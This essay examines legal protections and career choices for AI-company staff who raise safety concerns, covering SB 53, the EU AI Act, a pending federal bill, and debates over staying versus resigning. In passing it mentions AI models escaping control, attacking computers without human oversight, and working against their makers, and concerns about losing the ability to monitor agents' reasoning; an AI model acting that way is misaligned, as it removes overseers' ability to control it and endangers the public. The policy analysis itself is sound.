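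These figures don't show how likely retaliation is. Even a random sample of thirty cases would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The larger problem is that the lists contain only people who became well known, nearly always because their reports eventually had some effect. Suppose 1,000 employees raise a problem internally. Managers fix it for 900 of them, but retaliate against 45 of those 900. They ignore the other 100, who go to the press and become well known, and retaliate against 60 of them. The retaliation rate is 60 per cent among the well-known cases, but 10.5 per cent among everyone who spoke up.

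### Larger studies

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears federal employees' complaints of unfair treatment, surveyed a much broader group. Its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) found that in both 1992 and 2010, about a third of employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had also experienced threats or reprisals. That is well below the figure for the famous cases, but it relies on employees' perceptions, and American civil servants are harder to dismiss than the staff of an AI company.

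Outcomes look worse for employees who report fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Among employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, against 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap suggests that money matters even to people with moral motives. AI employees usually can't claim a comparable reward, and they have unusually high pay to lose.

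In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied reports that mostly never became public, using records from a company that runs reporting hotlines for about a thousand listed American firms. Firms where hotline use was one standard deviation higher went on to have about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 per cent lower settlements over three years. Early reports may let managers fix problems before they grow, or well-run firms may simply have both fewer problems and staff who trust the hotline. Either way, a rise in reports gives managers no reason to think the company is getting worse. The study measured what happened to the firms and provides little evidence about what happened to the people who called.

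### Early or late, inside or outside, named or anonymous

None of these studies compares people who spoke early with similar people who waited, but they do show how long reporting outside the company can take. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say that 30 to 50 people sift them, which would be ten to sixteen tips per person every week. The SEC is well established and has money to award. An AI employee in the United States has no equivalent office to approach, so a report sent to an official six weeks before a release may still be unread on release day, and only the company can reliably change that date.

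Most people who report seem to try the company first. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people behind fraud cases against drug companies in 2010, found that 18 of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the matter internally. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the same pattern among its author's sources, who raised the problem informally, usually more than once, then tried the official channel, and went to the press as a last resort.

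Anonymity protects people in a small team less than they might expect. If only four people have seen the evaluator's logs, a manager guessing at random has a one in four chance of naming the source, even if none of the four has complained before. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, four sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

Reporting under one's own name can also offer some protection. Beri and Baker note that retaliation is easier to see when everyone knows who made the report. An employer accused of punishing an anonymous reporter can say it didn't know who the reporter was. If the evaluator and three colleagues sign the test report together, they give up their anonymity but create a dated record that all four can produce later.

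### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Contracts can penalise employees for speaking even after they leave. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that these terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even by citing public facts. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

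In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. That last request resembles De George's condition about exhausting internal channels, but it makes the company responsible for providing channels that work. The signatories said that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

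A month later, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI said it had never meant to bar such reports. Bullock and Arnold think courts might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower. But an employee who cannot afford to test that in court may still keep quiet.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives some relief from confidentiality terms. It gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law. The evaluator can therefore talk to a lawyer before deciding anything. But the immunity depends on a suspected breach, and it does not cover telling a journalist.

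No reform so far deals directly with unvested shares. Taking back vested equity was unusual enough to cause a scandal, but nearly every company cancels unvested shares when someone leaves or is dismissed. Suppose the evaluator has $600,000 of shares that vest in four months. If a report under their own name carries a 10 per cent risk of dismissal before then, it costs them $60,000 on average. They could avoid this by waiting until the shares vest, but by then the model would have been out for about eleven weeks.

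### Four laws

The table sets out the main protections for someone in the evaluator's position. One of the four is still only a bill.

| Law | Who it covers | What they must reasonably believe | Who may receive the report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | That the information shows a breach of law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | In force |
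| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | That the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another such employee with authority to investigate | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, including contractors, applicants and former staff | That the information about a breach of the AI Act is true | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
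| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | That a company has broken federal law on AI, left its technology open to theft, or failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague able to act | Pending in the Senate |

### What SB 53 changed in California

Section 1102.5 is California's general whistleblower law. It also forbids employers to adopt policies that stop staff from reporting (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). Its main limit is that the employee has to point to a breach of law. Until recently, AI staff had little to report under it because few laws specified how safe a model had to be.

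SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, created legal duties for AI developers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Developers must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now report a breach of these duties under the state's general whistleblower law. A company that ignores its own published safety framework may therefore be breaking the law.

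This helps the evaluator only if the framework contains definite commitments. Bullock and Arnold had warned California's advisers against protecting only those who report violations of company policy, because that would give companies a reason to adopt weak policies. SB 53 does not limit protection to those reports, and a large developer must have a framework. But the developer can write a vague one, which would leave its employees with less to report.

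The act is also new in letting some safety staff report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. It defines such a danger narrowly. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause it in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

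The evaluator's case may well fall outside this. The safeguard is supposed to stop the model from helping people attack computers. If a criminal used the model to shut down a power grid, a person would have directed the attack, so on the Institute's reading the danger would not qualify, however many people the attack hurt. It would qualify if the model could plan and carry out the attack alone. The evaluator should therefore find out how much the model can do without supervision and include that in the report.

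The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, as atomic tests in Nevada were. This part of SB 53 would not protect a Google employee who feared what the Pentagon might lawfully do with Gemini. It doesn't protect contractors either, though frontier companies often hire them to attack models and look for faults. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, defined employees more broadly, but the governor vetoed it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility further.

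The act's wording may also leave employees less protected if they speak before a release than after it. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the protection applies if a developer "has violated" the act, and a company that plans to release a model without a promised safeguard may not have done so yet. An employee could argue that it has if the framework already required the safeguard during testing or internal use. Section 1102.5 is more helpful to someone who refuses a task, because it protects employees who decline to take part in an activity that would result in a violation. An evaluator who won't sign off on the release may therefore have a stronger claim than one who only complains about it.

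### Proving retaliation

A company that dismisses someone after a complaint usually gives a reason other than the complaint. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

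California law makes such a case somewhat easier to bring. An employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This favours people who reported early and in writing, because they can show that the complaint came before the bad performance review. Someone who kept quiet for eight months has no such record if the company then dismisses them.

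A court can order an employer to stop retaliating, and a successful plaintiff under SB 53 can recover legal fees. The public penalty is small, at up to $10,000 per violation for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Institute. The prospect of a lawsuit and the resulting publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

### Dangerous but lawful

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap in existing law with an invented case much like the evaluator's. A laboratory's tests show that its new model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee reports this to the government in confidence. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, it was doubtful whether that employee would have had any legal remedy if the company fired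 them.

Under SB 53, the misleading statement is probably now a breach if the company is large enough, and the employee could report it. But if the company announces that the safeguard is weak, explains that it considers the risk acceptable, and breaks no commitment, an employee who thinks the decision reckless has no breach to cite. California law does not protect a report about that decision unless the danger meets SB 53's definition.

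Lawmakers have closed this gap for other workers. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and railway workers may report hazardous conditions. Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect reports of illegality, with New York as the exception, and Bullock and Arnold cite a similar rule in Illinois. An evaluator in Manhattan may therefore have different protection from one in San Francisco who sees the same failed test.

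If the law protected every report of danger, a disgruntled employee could hand trade secrets to a competitor and call it a warning. Laws and bills on AI whistleblowing mostly address this by limiting who may receive a report. Neither California law lists journalists or independent watchdogs, and OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed passed sensitive information to recipients that included an outside review group.

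Even a protected report may go to an office that can do little. The Institute notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change anything. Most would-be reporters ask whether anyone will act, and they won't find this very reassuring.

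### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect someone who reports a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not exclude attacks that a person directs, so the evaluator's concern would fit it much better than it fits SB 53.

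Under this wording, telling the company first still helps an employee's case. The violation is the company's failure to respond, which is easier to prove if someone has told the company about the danger. An evaluator who reports to a manager and gets a dismissive answer would have a stronger case than one who goes straight to Congress.

An employee who won a case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation for other losses. The bill does not mention unvested shares, so a court would have to decide whether they count. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. Meta has used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book about the company. Delay would still be a problem, because an employee would have to give the Labor Department 180 days to decide before going to court.

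The bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Senator John Kennedy as saying that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible", and that it probably would be in the session after them too.

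Congress could also replace California's law. A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules for the most capable models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of one of the bill's sponsors, which says the package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft it came from had its own whistleblower protections. An employee who plans to rely on SB 53 next year can't be sure it will still apply in its present form.

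### Europe

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the act. The directive suits someone who wants to speak early, because it covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or are "very likely to occur". It also covers contractors and protects colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in the reporter's place. The Institute regrets that SB 53 leaves relatives out, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

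The gap in legal protection for people who report dangers that break no law is narrower in Europe too. The AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A company that knowingly releases such a model with a broken safeguard may be breaching that duty, even if it never promised anything about the safeguard.

An employee may report to the company or go directly to a public authority. The EU's AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. The law protects going public only in limited circumstances. One is when an authority has failed to act within the time allowed, usually three months, which is twice as long as the evaluator has. Another is when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

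The directive works through the national laws of EU member states. An evaluator employed in Paris could use those laws to fight a dismissal. One employed in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office if the company plans to sell the model in Europe, but could not rely on a European court for reinstatement.

### Company policies

Employees can plan better if they know how their company will handle a report. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the row over its agreements. In late 2025, Transformer criticised the policy as general, with few specific guarantees. The policy's reporting channels also ran through the legal team, which would have to defend the company in any dispute over a complaint. OpenAI was then the only major AI company with a published policy, and Anthropic was about to become the second. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did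 not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs.

Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative and co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, wants companies to go further and publish how many reports they receive and what they do about them. Employees could then see whether reports change anything, which they can't learn from a policy. OpenAI had not committed to publishing this information. One company, which Koch did not name, responded to the initiative's campaign by having its lawyers send a letter demanding that the campaign stop.

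SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety staff. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that developers must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. Someone with only a hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified them and retaliated.

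These intervals are too long for a release in six weeks. The evaluator would get one monthly update before then. If the quarterly summaries go out every thirteen weeks, the directors have a slightly less than even chance of getting one in time.

### Routes open to the evaluator before the release

This section assumes the evaluator is an employee in California and the company is a large developer under SB 53. An employment lawyer should check the details, and the evaluator can consult one in confidence before telling anyone else.

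The fastest route is still a written report to a manager, and its wording affects the evaluator's legal protection. If the evaluator writes only "The safeguard failed," the report describes a technical problem. Adding "our published framework requires a working one before release, and I believe that releasing without it would break SB 53" identifies a legal duty and gives the manager something specific to answer. The evaluator should keep a note of the date and the reply but leave the logs on the company's systems, because copying them home could give the company a legitimate reason for dismissal.

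If the manager does nothing within a few days, the evaluator can write to the company's leadership and the board's safety committee, and shouldn't wait for the quarterly summary. An evaluator who has not yet complained by name, and whose test results many people have seen, can use the anonymous channel instead. The evaluator can also decline to sign off on the release, on the ground that it would break the law.

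The evaluator can report to the attorney general at any time, since California does not require employees to raise the concern with the company first. Reporting makes most sense once the company has confirmed that it will go ahead with the release, or if the evaluator expects to lose access to the evidence. If the model will be sold in Europe, the evaluator could also report to the AI Office. Neither report is likely to stop a release within six weeks, but an official letter about the safeguard might make executives look at the test result again.

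Going to the press is the least protected route, because neither California law covers it. A contractor in the same job would lack California's protection on every route, unless a court decided that they were an employee. The evaluator would have almost as little protection if the framework contained no commitment about this safeguard and the model could attack only when a person directed it. They could still tell the manager, the leadership and the board, but they might have no claim under either California law if the company fired them for it.

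## Does keeping safety staff inside make projects safer?

If the company dismissed the evaluator for going to the press, it would lose someone who tests its safeguards. Many people who worry about AI give this as a reason for keeping such employees in their jobs. They say that safety-minded staff do useful work and inform executives' decisions, and that their replacements would probably care less about safety. On this view, an objection that ends in dismissal or resignation makes the company more dangerous.

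This retention argument is mostly an argument against leaving, and it supports silence only to the extent that speaking puts the job at risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of the evaluator's work does 10 units more good than a successor's would, and that objecting carries a 10 per cent risk of dismissal. The expected loss from objecting is then 1 unit, so the evaluator should still object if they expect it to do more than 1 unit of good. Someone who uses the argument to justify silence has to believe that dismissal is likely or that objecting would do almost no good.

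### Who takes over the work

When someone leaves, a company loses the difference between that person's work and their successor's. Suppose an evaluator finds ten serious faults a year and a successor would find seven. If hiring takes three months, the successor finds about five in the first year, so the company finds nearly five fewer faults that year and three fewer in each later year. If the evaluator joins an independent testing group and finds four faults a year that companies go on to fix, the world is slightly worse off in the first year and better off afterwards.

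The three-month gap matters most in the evaluator's case, because the release is six weeks away and no successor would start before then. An evaluator who resigned today would leave nobody in the post who understood the failed test. That is a good reason to stay at least until the company has decided on the release.

A company may also choose not to replace an employee who resigns. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, until he resigned in May 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that OpenAI then closed the team and said it would integrate the group across its research. If a company abolishes the post, all ten faults a year go uncaught instead of three.

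Staying does little good if an employee is easy to replace, because a successor would do the same work about as well. Employees who are hard to replace can do more good by staying, but they can also hurt the company more by threatening to leave. The retention argument is therefore strongest for the employees with the most leverage, who have the least reason to keep quiet.

Safety researchers who leave one company often join another. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Alberto notes in *The Singularity Paradox* that Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. All three stayed in the industry, but each move changed which company had their help.

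In an online debate about quitting, one defender of staying guessed that if only the worried researchers left, AI development would slow by 1 per cent and the field's awareness of the risks would fall by 10 per cent. An opponent replied that this ignores what people do after they leave. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and became a prominent critic, had done more good by leaving than he could have by staying. Both were guessing, but the opponent was right that the estimate should include later work. People who leave can keep working on the problem, and omitting that work biases the estimate towards staying.

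### Ten people on the inside

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris argued that even ten concerned employees could substantially improve safety at a company in a hurry. In his hypothetical company, leaders talk about AI risk but don't take seriously the possibility that an AI system might work against its makers. The ten employees do. They have little political capital, but the company lets people start projects without much permission. Shlegeris thought they could make this difference if their precautions took so little money and effort that letting them carry on was easier than firing them. They could also collect evidence of danger that might persuade others.

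Other researchers disputed how much the ten would get done. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost every useful precaution makes somebody's work harder, if only because the safety team has to keep asking colleagues for information. He thought ten people picked for their drive and political skill might succeed, but ten typical safety researchers probably wouldn't.

They also disagreed about computing power, which safety researchers need for experiments. Ten people in a research staff of 1,000 might expect 1 per cent of it. Shlegeris had suggested 3 per cent, and the critic with experience at Google expected about 0.3 per cent, though he thought even that would allow useful work. OpenAI's record supports the lower estimates. Its Superalignment team had two well-known leaders and a public promise of 20 per cent of the company's computing power, neither of which Shlegeris's ten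 would have. Yet Leike complained as he left that the team was "struggling for compute", Transformer reports.

Collecting evidence of danger is useful only if people outside the team see it. According to The Decoder, Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish, and that people trying to publish on the risks of highly capable AI felt a "chilling effect".

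Shlegeris usually advised people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though it depended on their skills. He thought one more person made much less difference at Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable precautions in place. By this reasoning, Leike was needed more at OpenAI than at Anthropic, the company he moved to. But if OpenAI would not give his team the means to work, he may have lost little by leaving.

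The argument for keeping safety staff inside is strongest at the companies where they are least likely to enjoy working. Shlegeris talked to many people who had left AI companies they considered too careless. Most had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most had not criticised their employers since leaving.

### Do insiders inform decisions?

David Robinson had the kind of job that supporters of staying have in mind. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned at the start of October 2026 and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

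Robinson influenced what OpenAI wrote down about safety more than how its staff worked day to day. An employee who objects to a release can cite the framework he helped to write, and outsiders can read the reports. But he concluded that better rules would not be enough without a stronger safety culture. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

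Insiders also can't inform a decision they don't know about. In autumn 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had been privately promoting a draft federal law on AI. Under the draft, as Wiblin describes it, the federal government could halt a model's training only by proving an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and the order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin says the secrecy made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. Anthropic's many worried employees had not prevented the draft, and the company promised to rewrite part of it after people criticised it fiercely online.

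### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years studying AI risk and other questions at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He joined even though he thought that technology like Anthropic's had at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people.

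Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help. A leading AI company is better placed than outsiders to study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, set an example for the industry and give governments credible warnings. He thought these benefits probably outweighed the harm Anthropic does by intensifying competition, but he was wary of any argument that relied on the company accepting crippling commercial losses for safety.

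He also denied that the answer depends on whether the company does more good than harm overall. He accepted that a new employee by default strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company usually does harm. But he thought a particular person's work can outweigh that harm. He knew safety researchers at institutions he considered worse than Anthropic and thought they were right to be there.

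Carlsmith set himself several safeguards.

- He agreed with Anthropic before he started that it would approve only what he wrote about his work there. He could publish anything else under his own name, and if he found that he no longer wrote as freely as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.
- He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his shares lose value.
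- He had published his main views on AI before joining, and intended to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company.
- He explained in public how far he endorsed Anthropic, and said that if joining proved to be a mistake he hoped to admit it and go.

The agreement about publishing is the strongest of these, because other people can see whether Carlsmith still criticises the company. The rest depend largely on him noticing a change in his own judgement, though readers can also look for one by comparing his earlier writing with what he says later.

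Carlsmith decided to accept shares, and critics objected. One said that people who judge whether a model is safe should not lose huge sums if they decide it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that his own shares barely affected his decisions, and that his friends, his status and his wish not to offend colleagues influenced him more. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that sways them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his and his family's security, and said he might give up the shares later.

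Owning shares can make an employee's objection more persuasive inside the company, because the employee is harder to dismiss as someone with nothing to lose. It doesn't make warnings more persuasive to outsiders, who struggle to tell which ones go against the company's interests.

### Credibility and recruitment

Well-known safety researchers also improve a company's reputation, whether or not they want to. Carlsmith worried that people would trust Anthropic too much because he joined, and he published his doubts partly to prevent that. But a job applicant or a member of Congress who hasn't read his long explanation may know only that someone prominent for warning about AI risk now works there.

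Nate Soares thinks this effect is large. He argues that companies use research on controlling AI as a main excuse for building dangerous systems, and that policymakers would be alarmed if everyone doing this research resigned together. Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, doubts they would be, because much of the ordinary work of getting a model to follow instructions looks like safety research to an outsider, so a company could point to the people who remained. If Nanda is right, mass resignation would achieve less than Soares hopes, but each researcher who stays also adds less to the company's credibility.

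A safety researcher's ideas can also help a company justify risky releases. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, now regrets helping to spread the phrase "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps and learning from each. In remarks quoted by thezvi, he says it became an excuse for shipping products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the policy had been a massive success, because if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, people learned that from the releases.

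Recruitment could matter more than reputation. Carlsmith conceded that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, which could make its researchers think alike and leave fewer people willing to criticise it. Each respected person who joins makes it easier for the next to join. Some of those recruits will work on safety, and others on making the models more powerful. Nobody in these debates offered a measurement of either effect, so employees weighing their own influence on recruitment must rely mostly on impressions.

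### The same argument for a whole company

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) applies a criticism of this reasoning to Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left around the end of August 2026. He believes Anthropic's founders sincerely thought the world would be better off if cautious people built the most powerful AI. But someone who believes this has a reason to keep Anthropic ahead of its rivals, and then a reason to give up any precaution that might make it fall behind. He writes that the company at first wasn't sure it should make models more capable at all, and later came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself.

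An employee can go through the same stages. They stay because a successor would care less about safety, then drop an objection because they might lose the job over it. They end up doing what the successor would have done, so the company gains nothing from having them instead.

Zarkesh adds that people who hold this view have a motive to think badly of their rivals, since the case for staying in the race is weaker if the others are responsible too. He noticed how much this had affected him only after he left. People who resign also have a motive to believe they were right to leave, so his change of mind is not proof. He does give Anthropic credit for costly decisions, including delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers to safety work.

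In a 2025 discussion, an Anthropic researcher who makes models more capable said his work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic influence. But he said he would probably quit if he believed that large fractions of the staff at other companies felt as he did. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 gave him some evidence about how they felt, but its signatories had not promised to quit, so he still couldn't count on them to stop if he did.

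### The argument over public statements

That discussion followed Bagiński and Buteau's appeal to safety researchers to say openly that they would prefer a ban to the current race. They also asked people outside the companies to praise researchers who join a company and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and say nothing. Otherwise, they argued, anyone who wants a well-paid job can claim to be improving the company from within.

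Nanda declined because he thought a ban was politically unrealistic and did not accept that safety research was hopeless without one. He also expected that a public statement would either go unnoticed or make people at the company resent the trouble it caused. He wasn't especially afraid of being fired, because firing a researcher for this would create a martyr. But he worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them about technical decisions.

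Soares replied that political leaders look to the companies for signs of danger, and may never respond properly if the people there keep their real views to themselves to preserve influence. If a company let its researchers give interviews only on condition that they never called the race insane, he thought they would do better to leave and say why. Nanda admitted that listeners might draw false conclusions from his own careful interviews, which he considered a real drawback but one worth accepting.

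Nanda and Soares nearly agreed about speaking inside the company. Nanda favoured a well-argued internal memo over a public campaign, and Soares accepted that for a little-known researcher, honest attempts to change colleagues' minds were probably better than public ones. Neither defended staying completely silent. The evaluator could follow both men's advice by circulating the test result and arguing about it at work.

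How much speaking up harms an employee seems to depend on the employer. The Anthropic researcher with the conditional position said he regularly criticised the race to colleagues and found it did him little harm. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, although in hindsight he often couldn't name anything specific he should have feared.

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, two Anthropic employees made his claims more credible without giving up their own jobs. Evan Hubinger publicly confirmed that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried (Nolan). Their example shows that an employee doesn't always have to choose between speaking out and staying.

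Speaking openly may have been easier for them than it would be elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Wiblin, so Hubinger's estimate hardly contradicted his employer. At OpenAI, Joshua Achiam publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" while still working there. But the company had just dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its main technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He says managers told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but he believes the reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think (The Indian Express, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*).

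Financial Express reports that OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Even if the denial is true, colleagues who believe Korbak may become more cautious and tell executives less. The company would then lose much of the benefit of keeping them.

### What followed when people left

Public resignations have differed a lot in what people said and what happened next. The February 2026 cases are the hardest to judge. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* found that Mrinank Sharma's letter gave few specifics, and ABC Money's *The AI Safety Expert Who Leaked OpenAI’s Darkest Internal Report* (2026) gives Zoë Hitzig's reason in a single line.

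| Who left, and when | Work | Main reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance research, OpenAI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI approached human ability | OpenAI stopped enforcing exit terms that barred criticism |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-led Superalignment, OpenAI | Safety had come second to products | OpenAI closed the team, and he joined Anthropic |
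| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led safeguards research, Anthropic | Pressure to set aside what matters most | No clear effect on the company |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Research, OpenAI | Psychological and social risks of advertising in ChatGPT | No clear effect on the company |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Training new models, OpenAI and then Anthropic | Both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself | Huge publicity and support from colleagues |
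| David Robinson, October 2026 | Led safety reports, OpenAI | Weak safety culture | A colleague still at OpenAI endorsed his main criticism |
| Shaya Zarkesh, about August 2026 | Research infrastructure, Anthropic | No longer confident that the company makes the world better | He published his reasons only in November |

The clearest change at an employer followed Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI, but it concerned the contract he had refused to sign rather than how the company builds its models. Leike asked for much more when he urged OpenAI to put safety first, and the company closed his team. These two cases suggest that a company will concede a narrow, embarrassing point more readily than it will change its priorities.

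Sharma had a more senior safety job than Coxon but got much less attention. He had developed defences against the use of AI in bioterrorism and wrote of a world "in peril" from several connected crises, but his letter contained no demand that Anthropic could accept or refuse. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked its footnotes and closing poem. Coxon wrote plainly that neither company was acting responsibly. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that his first post had 169 million views within about a week. The post also came less than two months after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, so timing may explain the attention as much as plain language does.

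Within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman agreed. Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Coxon probably made it easier for them to say so, but staff had been organising since July, and Amodei may have begun his 3,800-word essay before Coxon resigned. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention that began with Coxon's post and grew when the chief executives spoke, so his effect is hard to separate from theirs.

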